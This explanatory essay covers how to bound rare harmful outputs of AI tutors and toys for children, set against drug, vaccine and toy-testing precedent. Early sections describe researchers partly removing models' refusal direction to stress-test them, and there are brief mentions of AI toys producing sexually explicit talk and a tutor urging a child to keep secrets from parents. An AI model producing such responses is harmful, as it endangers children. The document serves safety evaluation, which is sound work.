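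In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built altered versions of five open models. They found the direction in each model's internal activity that goes with refusing a request, then partly removed it. They also blended each altered model with the original to limit how much the two differed. The test prompts were 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

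Testing one response per request can miss harmful responses that repeated sampling finds. Llama 3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the likeliest next word. When it responded to each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of them. Importance sampling came close to the same results with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs (at best, about 500 per request), plus some extra work to tune the altered model.

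Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against those 10,000 outputs. A failure much rarer than 1 in 10,000 seldom appears in a sample of that size, so the agreement is good evidence only for risks of about 1 in 10,000 or higher. Some of their estimates are below 1 in a billion, which no plain random sample can confirm.

The estimator is correct on average, but a single run can badly underestimate the risk if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. Suppose the tutor also has a subtler fault. In 1 of every 1,000 responses, it encourages a child, in a kind tone, to keep a secret from her parents. The altered version, which the company made bluntly harmful, does this only 1 time in 100,000. A run of 500 outputs from the altered version will miss this fault 99.5 percent of the time, and the estimate will then be about 1 in 10,000, when the real risk is 11 in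 10,000. In the rare run that includes the fault, the estimate jumps to about 20 percent.

Importance sampling also estimates the risk for given prompts, not for the population of children. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times and found that an innocent change of wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk with Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for a tester's wording may therefore be useless when a ten-year-old asks the same question in different words.

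To estimate the risk to children, the company would have to apply the method to a random sample of their messages. The method, like repeating a prompt, reduces only the chance variation in the tutor's responses. If 1 message in 10,000 accounts for nearly all the risk, a sample of 3,000 messages will contain none of those messages 74 percent of the time.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the risk of requests they had held back, but they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so almost every held-back request was a rewording of one they had already measured. Children will bring up subjects that nobody has measured. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which a tutoring company that rents its model from a large developer usually doesn't have.

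### Bounds with a guarantee

An estimate from importance sampling can be too high or too low, but Nazeri and colleagues offer a figure that can't be too high. They treat all of a model's possible responses to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a *token* (a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every branch, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of the response that path produces.

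Their algorithm searches the tree for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds, so more computing can only raise the sum. Since it finds only some of the harmful responses, the sum can't exceed the true probability of harm. This holds with certainty, not just 95 percent confidence, even if the search is poorly guided.

The guarantee holds only if the tester has the model's exact token probabilities, and it applies to one prompt at fixed settings. It also requires a definition of harm under which a response that has become harmful stays harmful however it continues. A list of banned words meets this condition, and the published experiments that stated a definition used such lists. Many harms to children don't meet it, because they depend on the whole response. An AI tutor may describe a dangerous dare and then explain why nobody should try it, or wait until its last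 sentence to suggest talking to a trusted adult.

The guaranteed figure is also a lower bound on harm, so it can refute a claim that a product is safe but can't support one. For the upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use the ordinary Clopper-Pearson calculation, which their search doesn't improve. With a budget of 1,000 tokens per experiment, the lower bounds ranged from zero to 1.3 in a million and the upper bounds from 3.8 to 28.4 percent. Even in the best case, the upper bound was about 75,000 times the lower one.

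The upper bounds are so high because 1,000 tokens allow only about 11 to 95 responses, and a larger budget would lower them at the usual slow rate. Many of the lower bounds are too small to matter. One is below 1 in 10^33, a rate so low that no realistic number of children would ever get such a response. In practice, the method is useful for finding real examples of harmful responses that the company can then fix.

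### Extending a line from the worst cases

Another approach is to estimate how likely each prompt is to draw a harmful response. A prompt that draws a safe response in one test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful one, and this chance varies from prompt to prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures it for every prompt in a test set and uses the highest values to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set.

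Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the highest scores rise by nearly the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of children's messages to the tutor has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful response, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

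| Share of messages | Chance of a harmful response is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 messages might produce no harmful responses, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 messages will probably produce one about once in every 60 attempts.

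Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

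Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful response takes far more computing. A smaller experiment with repeated responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku gave more accurate forecasts, which were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. In every case, an AI model wrote the test and deployment prompts in the same way. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts change after launch, and their forecasts have no confidence intervals.

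In a later check on real users' prompts, forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took prompts labelled "toxic" from a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They had divided the prompts at random into test and deployment sets, so a change in users' behaviour can't explain the errors.

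Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the measured scores. If it bends upwards, the worst cases are worse than the forecast. The second is that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If 1 prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test set of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts after launch will contain about 100. A line fitted to the scores of the other prompts cannot reveal them. For a children's product, the missing kind might be a child's description of abuse at home in words that no tester thought of.

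They propose training the model until its worst failures follow the forecast line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but on the toxic prompts the typical improvement for one small model was about threefold. A regulator would still need to test new kinds of prompts to check whether the training had worked on those too.

Checking the first assumption takes a lot of data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer in two versions of one model. With 2,000 prompts per version, the difference seemed large and the fitted curves passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank thirtyfold and practically disappeared. By Zhou's calculation, detecting even a fairly large difference in shape takes at least 1,570 extreme scores per version, which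 means about 31,400 prompts. This result doesn't refute the method of Jones and colleagues, who assume a shape instead of estimating it, but it suggests that a company with a thousand prompts can't tell whether the assumed shape is right.

If a forecast puts the risk above the limit, the company therefore has good reason to delay the launch and investigate, but a forecast below the limit isn't enough to approve a product for children.

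### Telling a real saving from a hidden assumption

A saving is real when the method replaces gradings with something that the company has measured. Pinterest has a risk score for its posts and knows each one's chance of selection, and a tester with a model's weights can compute exactly how likely each output was. The danger lies in whatever the measurements don't cover, and a retailer can ask for a test aimed at that gap:

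| Method | What may be false | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | The classifier flags nearly all harmful conversations | Grade a random sample of unflagged ones and publish their bound separately |
| Importance sampling | The altered model fails in all the ways the real one does | Repeat the estimate with a model altered in a different way, and check that both reproduce failures already known from real use |
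| Tail extrapolation | The worst prompts after launch resemble the worst in the test | Leave out a whole subject, such as self-harm, and see whether the forecast covers it |

The company can also test its method on a milder fault, such as rude remarks, that is common enough to measure by plain random sampling. If the two results disagree, the method is unreliable. If they agree, the method works for faults of that kind and frequency, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it works for a grave harm a thousand times rarer.

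Readers can find many hidden assumptions with a simple calculation. If a company grades n conversations and finds no harm, it can't support an upper bound on the harm rate below about 3/n without assuming something about the harm its classifier misses. This is true however the company divides its grading between flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose a toy maker grades 5,000 conversations, finds no harm and claims a rate below 1 in 100,000. The grading supports a bound of about 1 in 1,700 at best, so the remaining factor of 60 comes from an assumption. The assumption may be reasonable, but the toy maker has to state it and give evidence for it before a retailer can rely on the claim.

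## What evidence children's medicines need

Drug regulators accept that a clinical trial can't rule out every rare harm. They state in advance the lowest rate of side effects they expect a trial to measure, and rely on evidence from after the launch for rarer ones. Trials are much larger when there is reason to suspect a particular serious harm.

### What 1,500 patients can show

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, set the usual numbers in a guideline called E1. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten their lives. It expects about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in all, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. By the rule of three, those numbers support these limits on the rate of a side effect:

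| Patients | Time on the drug | Upper bound if no patient is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 600 | Six months | 0.5% |
| 300 | Six months | 1% |
| 100 | One year | 3% |

Most side effects first appear within a few months, so E1 allows a much smaller group for the full year. Under E1, companies should measure side effects that affect about 1 percent of patients within three months, but not those that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000. If a side effect affects 1 in 1,000 patients, a company that treats 1,500 has a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If it affects 1 in 10,000, the chance is 14 percent, and doctors could easily mistake a single case for an illness the patient would have had anyway.

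E1 calls for more patients or longer treatment when animal studies or related drugs suggest a harm that develops late, when a similar drug has caused a specific serious harm, or when the new drug might add to an illness that is already common. It may also do so when the benefit is small, uncertain or limited to a few of those treated, as with some preventive treatments for healthy people. Fewer patients may be enough if the disease is rare. At the time, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required surveillance after the launch.

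### Why trials in children are smaller

Young children can't consent to research, so their parents decide for them. Many childhood diseases are also rare, which leaves few patients to recruit. ICH's guideline on children's medicines, E11(R1), requires enough prospect of benefit to justify the risk of giving a child an experimental drug. Enrolling more children than a trial needs is therefore both an ethical and a practical problem.

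The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2021 that it had accepted safety data from 500 to 3,000 children, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. If no child had a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.6 percent with 500 children and 0.1 percent with 3,000.

Regulators can accept such small numbers partly because they also use evidence from adults or older children, a practice called *extrapolation*. E11(R1) allows this when the disease and the expected response to the drug are similar enough in both groups. ICH's *Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), known as E11A, adds a comparison of how the body absorbs, processes and responds to the drug. Under E11A, similarity is a matter of degree, and companies should design their studies to address whatever remains uncertain.

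For example, most heart failure in adults has different causes from heart failure in children. But one cause, a weakened and enlarged heart muscle, is similar in both, so evidence from adults with that condition can support treatment of children who have it. By contrast, if a drug acts only on a receptor that babies lack in their first six months, evidence from adults does not help predict whether it will work in those babies.

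Regulators used to reject extrapolation for safety. E11A now permits it, but calls for particular attention to children's own safety data when a drug belongs to a new class, has known age-related risks, has caused harm in adults that would matter especially in children, or has a small gap between an effective dose and a toxic one. Corticosteroids, for instance, can slow a child's growth, which no trial in adults could reveal. E11A sets no minimum number of children and discourages arbitrary minimums, so a company has to use what is known about the drug to justify how many children it studies.

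Too little extrapolation is also a problem. RAPS (2024) reports that information about use in children has typically reached drug labels seven to ten years after approval for adults, a delay that ICH attributes to differing rules on extrapolation.

### The harm that RotaShield's trials missed

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Each year in the late 1990s, it sent about 50,000 American children to hospital and killed about 20, and it killed about 600,000 worldwide. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine in the United States.

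The trials had produced weak evidence of a risk. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed *intussusception*, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with one of 4,633 infants who got a placebo. These figures came from 27 trials of several related vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

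The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccines, but six cases are too few to show that the vaccines caused the difference. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39 percent of the time. The makers listed the condition as a possible side effect, and a federal advisory committee recommended watching for it.

By July 1999, the national reporting system VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared them with the number expected by chance. Babies had received about 1.5 million doses, and intussusception normally affects about 51 in 100,000 infants a year. Multiplying the doses by that rate and by 7/365 gives about 15 cases in the week after a dose, even if the vaccine is harmless. VAERS had 11 such cases among infants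 vaccinated before June, so the reports showed no excess.

But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so CDC looked at hospital records, which don't depend on voluntary reports. At a large health plan in California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, with an interval from 0.7 to 50. Records from Minnesota also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. The evidence wasn't conclusive, but CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm.

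In a much stronger later study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (2001), Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants matched by age and birth hospital. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after a first dose. Murphy and colleagues estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The maker had already withdrawn RotaShield in October 1999.

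This *case-control* design is efficient for rare harms because it starts with the children who were harmed. Researchers would have had to follow more than 800,000 healthy infants for a year to find 429 cases.

### A trial designed around one rare harm

RotaShield's withdrawal changed the evidence required of the next vaccines. Merck was already developing RotaTeq, and it designed a trial called REST to assess the risk of intussusception. According to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), safety data for a new vaccine usually come from 5,000 to 10,000 subjects. REST enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries and gave half of them a placebo.

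Even a trial of that size would produce few cases. Merck assumed 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year and 102 days of risk for each infant, covering the weeks after three doses. With 60,000 infants, it could expect about eight cases across both groups.

REST had one rule for stopping the trial and another for accepting the vaccine as safe. A committee that didn't know who had received the vaccine checked each suspected case. A separate safety board then learned which group the infant belonged to and plotted the case on a chart. The board could recommend stopping once the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the *relative risk* (the rate with the vaccine divided by the rate with the placebo) rose above one. Six cases with the vaccine and none with the placebo would have been enough, since six cases would split that way only once in 64 times if the vaccine were harmless.

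To pass, the vaccine had to finish the trial without crossing the stopping line, and the upper end of the interval could be no higher than ten. With eight cases, the vaccine would pass if each group had four, but not if the vaccine group had five and the other group three. Merck planned to enrol 60,000 infants and, if the vaccine had not yet passed, to add groups of 10,000 up to a total of 100,000. It wrote this plan before the trial and adjusted the final interval to account for it, unlike a company that decides to extend a test after seeing a disappointing result.

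Checking after every case gave the board many chances to stop the trial of a harmless vaccine by mistake. Merck accepted this because it erred on the side of protecting the infants in the trial. In simulations, if the vaccine added no risk, the trial had a 6 percent chance of stopping early and the vaccine had a 94 percent chance of passing. If the vaccine had RotaShield's pattern of risk, the trial had an 85 to 91 percent chance of stopping early. The board also monitored the first week after each dose separately, because most of RotaShield's cases had occurred then.

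The trial had to find nearly every case, because so few were expected that missing two or three could have reversed the result. Staff called or visited families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9 percent of the infants.

Results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the passing rule, so Merck enrolled another 10,000. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo within 42 days of a dose. After adjustment for the staged design, the relative risk was 1.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Over a full year, there were 12 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group.

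RotaTeq had passed, but the confidence interval was still wide. At its upper end, a relative risk of 6.4, the vaccine would cause roughly one extra case for every 1,300 infants, given the placebo group's rate. The evidence against a risk like RotaShield's came largely from the separate monitoring of the first week. *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis* (2006) reported a similar result for a rival vaccine, Rotarix, in a trial of 63,225 infants, with six cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group.

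### The smaller risk found after licensing

Both newer vaccines turned out to carry a small risk. Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013), in *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, analysed insurance records covering 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq. They estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses (interval 0.2 to 3.2), roughly a tenth of RotaShield's risk. At that rate, we would expect about half an extra case among REST's vaccinated infants, so the trial had no realistic chance of detecting the risk.

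Yih and colleagues used each vaccinated child as their own comparison. They found five confirmed cases in the first week after a first dose and three in the three weeks from day 22 to day 42, so the daily rate was five times as high in the first week. Because the condition becomes more common as babies grow, the rate would be expected to be higher in the later weeks, and adjusting for age raised the ratio to 9.1. Half a million first doses yielded eight cases for this comparison, and the interval for the ratio was 2.2 to 39.

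An earlier American study of 309,844 first doses had found no significant increase in intussusception, but it couldn't rule out 1.5 extra cases per 100,000. Studies in several countries have since found between one and six extra cases per 100,000, according to NEJM Clinician. The risk may also vary between populations. MDedge's *No increased intussusception risk from rotavirus vaccine in Africa* describes a study that found one case in the week after the first dose and five in the week after the second. That was no more than the background rate, but there were too few cases to rule out a small increase.

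The newer vaccines stayed in use because their benefits are much larger than this risk. If 90 percent of 3.8 million American babies get RotaTeq each year, 1.5 extra bowel obstructions per 100,000 babies comes to about 51 a year. Rotavirus had been putting 50,000 American children in hospital every year, and in REST the vaccine reduced hospital stays and emergency visits for the main rotavirus strains by 94.5 percent.

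The balance between a vaccine's benefits and harms can differ from place to place. The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield would have caused an estimated 340 to 680 extra cases of intussusception a year in the United States, where doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids. *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001) notes that the balance would be substantially different in countries where the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children.

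### Covid-19 vaccines for ages 5 to 11

By mid-2021, doctors had seen cases of *myocarditis*, an inflammation of the heart, in teenagers and young adults after Covid-19 vaccination. Pfizer and Moderna were already testing their vaccines in younger children. The FDA told them that their trials were too small to detect such rare effects and asked for 3,000 children aged 5 to 11, according to HealthDay's *Pfizer, Moderna to Expand Vaccine Studies in Young Children* (2021), which cites The New York Times. *Moderna will expand its child COVID vaccine study* (Perrone and Johnson, 2021) reports that Moderna had planned to test about 7,000 children under 12 and confirmed that it would enlarge its study.

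Pfizer first submitted data on 1,518 vaccinated children, then added 1,591 more. FDA's *EUA amendment request for Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) reports no myocarditis among the 3,109. Adding the second group lowered the upper bound on the myocarditis rate from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 1,000. But a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000 children would still have produced no cases in a group this size about 73 percent of the time. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the trial had too few volunteers to detect highly rare side effects. Half of the added children had also been followed for less than two and a half weeks after their second dose, which is too short to learn much about later effects.

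The FDA filled the gap by extrapolating from older age groups. To judge whether the vaccine worked, it compared the children's antibody levels with those of people aged 16 to 25, in whom a larger trial had already shown protection. To estimate the risk of myocarditis, it used insurance records of 12- to 15-year-olds and assumed that younger children faced the same risk, even though their dose was a third as large.

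The FDA then compared predicted cases of myocarditis with predicted cases of Covid-19 prevented. The vaccine's benefits clearly outweighed its risks in most scenarios. But if Covid-19 fell to its lowest level of that summer, the model predicted more cases of myocarditis than hospital stays prevented. The FDA thought the benefits might still be greater in that scenario, because the two kinds of hospital stay differ in seriousness and the vaccine also prevents illness outside hospital. Surveillance after the launch found that myocarditis was much rarer at ages 5 to 11 than in teenage boys, so the assumption had been cautious.

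### Duties after approval and the weakness of voluntary reports

Vaccine makers in the United States must report to VAERS any adverse event they are told about. Regulators can also ask for further studies. For RotaTeq, they requested controlled studies after licensing, and two were under way by 2008, one with about 44,000 infants and the other with about 90,000. Both studies compared the number of cases with a stopping boundary as new cases came in.

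VAERS relies on doctors, parents and others to notice a problem and report it. According to Kombo and colleagues, it had 99 reports of intussusception after RotaShield by December 1999, up from 15 in July. The CDC had recommended suspending vaccination in July, so most of the new reports were probably about infants vaccinated earlier, whose doctors reported the illness only after hearing about the investigation. Publicity can therefore increase the number of reports, and there may be few reports because nobody is looking for the problem.

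Voluntary reports can still give the earliest warning. In June 2021, reports to VAERS showed raised rates of myocarditis in young men after Covid-19 vaccination, while a more systematic network of health plans had not flagged the problem, RAPS reported. Systematic records also contain errors. Yih and colleagues checked 267 possible cases of intussusception, found through billing codes, against medical charts and confirmed only 124. The rest were doubtful or wrong, as unchecked flags from an AI grader can be.

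### Simulated conversations and exposed children

The maker of the AI tutor can test far more cheaply than Merck could. It could simulate 34,035 conversations, one for every infant who got RotaTeq in REST, without recruiting any families. If none contained a harmful output, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs would be about 1 in 11,000 for conversations like those tested.

REST, however, measured what happened to infants. A simulation measures only what the tutor writes, so it can't show whether a child sleeps less, confides less in friends or acts on bad advice. In this respect, simulated conversations are closer to a drug's laboratory tests, which help a company decide whether to proceed but don't replace a trial in people.

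For some harms, simulation is still the right test before launch, because nobody should let a distressed child use an untested tutor to see whether it encourages self-harm. For slower effects, such as emotional dependence, a company would need to follow real children, with consent and supervision. If 3,000 children used the tutor for a school term and none developed a defined problem, the upper bound on the problem's rate would be 1 in 1,000 children per term. That evidence would be about as strong as Pfizer's on myocarditis.

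E11A's approach to extrapolation also applies to AI products, though the questions differ. Evidence from adults or teenagers helps if ten-year-olds raise similar subjects, the tutor responds to them in the same way, and the same response affects them similarly. The last condition will often fail. For example, a ten-year-old may believe a chatbot that claims to be a loyal friend, even if an adult would not. A company that relies on data from older users should show which of these conditions hold and test the rest in the age group it sells to.

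Medicine doesn't require a trial like REST for every product, so following its example wouldn't mean requiring one for every homework tutor. Such a requirement could be too demanding, since books and most other software go on sale without any trial, and a chatbot would be obsolete by the end of a four-year trial like REST. Merck needed 70,000 infants because a similar vaccine had already harmed some. An AI toy deserves extra scrutiny for the same reason, since testers have drawn sexually explicit talk from several competing toys. E1's stricter standard for small or uncertain benefits is also relevant, because most children who play with a talking bear are healthy and nobody has shown that the bear does them much good.

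### Benefits, control groups and changing models

A vaccine's benefits and harms can both be counted in hospital stays, but an AI tutor's benefit might be better marks, which are hard to weigh against a response that encourages a child to starve. The company should still measure the benefit, because an untested claim that the tutor helps children learn doesn't justify any risk. Even a measured benefit to most children doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable for the few who are in distress.

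A test needs a control group when it counts harms that also occur without AI, such as loneliness or self-harm. It doesn't need one to count harmful replies, such as the tutor telling a child to hide self-harm, because the transcript shows that the tutor wrote them. To find out whether the tutor makes loneliness or self-harm more common, a company could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of willing families and to the rest a term later. When a harm is too rare for that, investigators could borrow the case-control design and compare the chatbot use of children who were harmed with that of similar children who were not.

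The company could also test an update by giving the new version of the tutor to a random half of its accounts and keeping the old version for the rest. Under REST's stopping rule, it should withdraw the new version if the first six children to receive a grave response were all using it. This test would show which version is worse, but not how much harm either causes compared with having no tutor. E1 makes the same point about trials that compare two drugs without a placebo. The people who apply the stopping rule should be independent of the company, as REST's safety board was.

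The hardest part of drug surveillance to copy is collecting evidence for years on a product that doesn't change. Yih and colleagues could combine more than five years of RotaTeq doses because every infant got essentially the same vaccine. If Merck had changed it every three months, each version would have had about 23,000 first doses, fewer than in REST, and the risk would have been almost impossible to detect. A company can't pool evidence from different versions of its AI tutor without showing that they behave alike, so it has to retest its safety claim after updates.

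AI companies have a great advantage over vaccine makers because they can know exactly how many conversations took place and search the logs for failures that no parent reported. An AI tutor with a million conversations a day could gather as much evidence in a week as a vaccine gathers in years, provided the company grades a proper sample. A company that waited for complaints would lose this advantage and, like VAERS, miss problems that nobody reports.

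## How toys and child-resistant packages are tested

US toy rules rarely specify how many toys a manufacturer must test. For many physical hazards, testing a few is enough because all toys of one design are nearly identical. An AI toy's responses differ from one conversation to the next, so the test for child-resistant packages is a closer precedent. That test uses panels of children and fixed sample sizes, and it allows a stated share of failures.

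### From the small-parts cylinder to the certificate

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) bans toys for children under three that are small enough to choke on or that shed pieces of that size. Testers check this with a cylinder about as wide as a young child's fully expanded throat, according to CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling*.

The eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations, gives the procedure in *Size requirements and test procedure*. A tester puts the toy in the cylinder without squeezing it. If the toy fits entirely inside, in any orientation, it fails. If it doesn't fit, the tester treats it roughly and then puts each piece that has come off into the cylinder. The toy fails if any piece fits, not counting paper, fabric or string.

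Testers simulate rough treatment with "use and abuse" tests. For toys meant for babies up to 18 months, eCFR's *Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys and other articles* calls for ten drops from 4.5 feet onto vinyl tile over concrete. The tester also twists any part a child could grip, then pulls it with a force of 10 pounds for ten seconds. If a force can be applied in more than one way, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the way that creates the most severe conditions.

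Toys must also meet ASTM F963, a standard that Congress made mandatory in 2008. It covers sharp points, heavy metals, cords, magnets, overheating batteries and many other hazards. The section on sound-producing toys limits how loud they are. CPSC's summary of the version for toys made since April 2024 lists no requirement about what a toy may say, so a talking bear could meet the standard and still tell a child where to find knives.

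Toys for children aged 12 or under must be tested by an outside laboratory. CPSC has accepted more than 600 laboratories to do this testing, according to its *Third Party Testing*. The manufacturer or importer then uses the results to issue a certificate that the toy complies.

The rule on sample size, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *General requirements*, requires enough samples to give "a high degree of assurance" that the tests accurately show whether the toy complies. A manufacturer may submit fewer samples if its toys are uniform, but may need to submit more if they vary. If any sample fails, the manufacturer must find and address the cause before certifying the toy, even if all the other samples passed.

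Several companies asked CPSC to clarify "high degree of assurance", and one suggested a statistical confidence limit. In *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011), CPSC declined to set a figure such as 95 percent. It argued that statistical methods would be hard to apply to every manufacturing process and that small manufacturers might have to test more. It also rejected one company's proposal that a long record of safe products should replace testing. A retailer could reasonably refuse to accept an AI company's reputation in place of tests.

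### Why a few toys can be enough

Suppose a toy bear's plastic eye comes off under a 10-pound pull because the peg behind it is too short. Every bear has the same peg, so testing one bear is enough to find the fault. In clustered-data terms, the correlation between bears is close to 1, so testing a thousand bears provides little more information than testing one.

However, the test can't show that the bears are alike. If ten bears pass and the company knows nothing about how the factory made them, the upper bound on the share of faulty bears is 26 percent. To claim a much lower bound, the company needs evidence about the manufacturing process, such as proof that all the pegs come from one mould.

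When companies retest toys that are still in production, CPSC requires evidence that the samples represent the rest. In CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification Regarding Representative Samples* (2012), one commenter proposed accepting any sample that the maker didn't know to be different from the other toys. Another proposed accepting anything except a "golden sample", one made differently from the rest. CPSC rejected both ideas because a maker can be unaware of a difference that exists. For example, the first 400 toys in a run of 100,000 are representative only if the maker has reason to think the other 99,600 are like them. Random sampling provides such a reason, and a highly uniform process such as die casting can too.

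Two AI toy bears that run the same version of the same model may be even more alike than two plastic pegs. But the same bear can answer a question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth. The company therefore has to sample conversations, since testing more bears adds little information.

Another advantage of physical tests is that one severe test covers all the milder ones, since a seam that survives a 10-pound pull will normally survive a 5-pound one. Conversations have no such order of severity. KORA's results suggest that a toy bear that refuses a crude request may still respond badly to a lonely child's gentle question.

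Some hazards of AI toys come from the design and are the same in every unit, so testers can check for them with one toy. For example, a tester can examine one teddy bear to learn whether its microphone listens whenever the bear is on, or whether parents can delete the recordings.

The CPSC requires new tests after a material change to a toy's design or manufacture. It also requires tests of continuing production at least once a year, or every two years if the company has a documented plan for testing its own production. These rules suit toys that stay the same once a child owns them, but a test result for an AI toy applies only until the next software update. Children Now (2026), which backed a Californian ban on chatbot toys, points out that updates can change a toy's behaviour after purchase and that one flaw could affect millions of children at once.

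### The children who test medicine packages

US law requires child-resistant packages for many medicines and household chemicals. Testers ask young children to open a package to find out whether it qualifies. The full procedure is in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations.

Each group has 50 children, aged from about three and a half to just over four. Thirty percent are 42 to 44 months old, 40 percent are 45 to 48 months and 30 percent are 49 to 51 months. No more than 20 percent of a group may come from one site, and no tester may test more than 30 percent of the children.

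The children sit in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester gives each of them a package and says, "Please try to open this for me." They have five minutes. If either child hasn't succeeded, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how, tells them they can use their teeth if they haven't already, and gives them five more minutes.

No more than 15 percent of the children may open the package in the first five minutes, before the demonstration, and no more than 20 percent may open it over the full ten minutes.

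The test once used a fixed panel of 200 children, according to the Federal Register (1994). The Federal Register (1995) announced a sequential test that can reach a decision with fewer. It starts with 50 children and adds another 50 whenever the result is unclear, up to 200. The counts in this table are cumulative:

| Children tested | Openings in 5 minutes: pass | Openings in 5 minutes: fail | Openings in 10 minutes: pass | Openings in 10 minutes: fail | Upper bound on the 10-minute opening rate at the pass limit |
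|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more | 19.9% |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more | 22.2% |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more | 22.5% |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more | 25.2% |

The last column gives the 95 percent upper bound for a test that used that number of children from the start. This column is not in the regulation.

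### What a pass proves about the package

A package that passes with the first 50 children was opened by far fewer of them than the standard allows. Five openings in 50 is a rate of 10 percent, and the upper bound on that rate is just below the 20 percent allowed. For the first five minutes, three openings in 50 give an upper bound of 14.8 percent, just below the 15 percent allowed.

The test becomes easier to pass as more children are tested. After 200 children, a package can pass with 40 openings, or exactly 20 percent, so its true opening rate may well be higher. If the children's results are independent, a package that 20 percent of children can open has about a 54 percent chance of meeting the ten-minute limits, and one that 25 percent can open has about a 6 percent chance. A pass therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only opening rates above about 25 percent.

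This is far more lenient than the zero-failure plan for the AI tutor, under which a product exactly at its limit has a 5 percent chance of passing. The packaging rule favors the manufacturer in close cases. If a retailer likewise allowed up to three harmful conversations in 3,000 when testing AI toys, a toy with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 65 percent of the time.

The two children in a pair may talk and watch each other, so one child's success can help the other, and their results aren't fully independent. If the correlation within pairs were 0.3, 200 children would provide only as much information as about 154 independent ones. The limits on sites and testers keep one unusual nursery or one encouraging adult from having too much influence.

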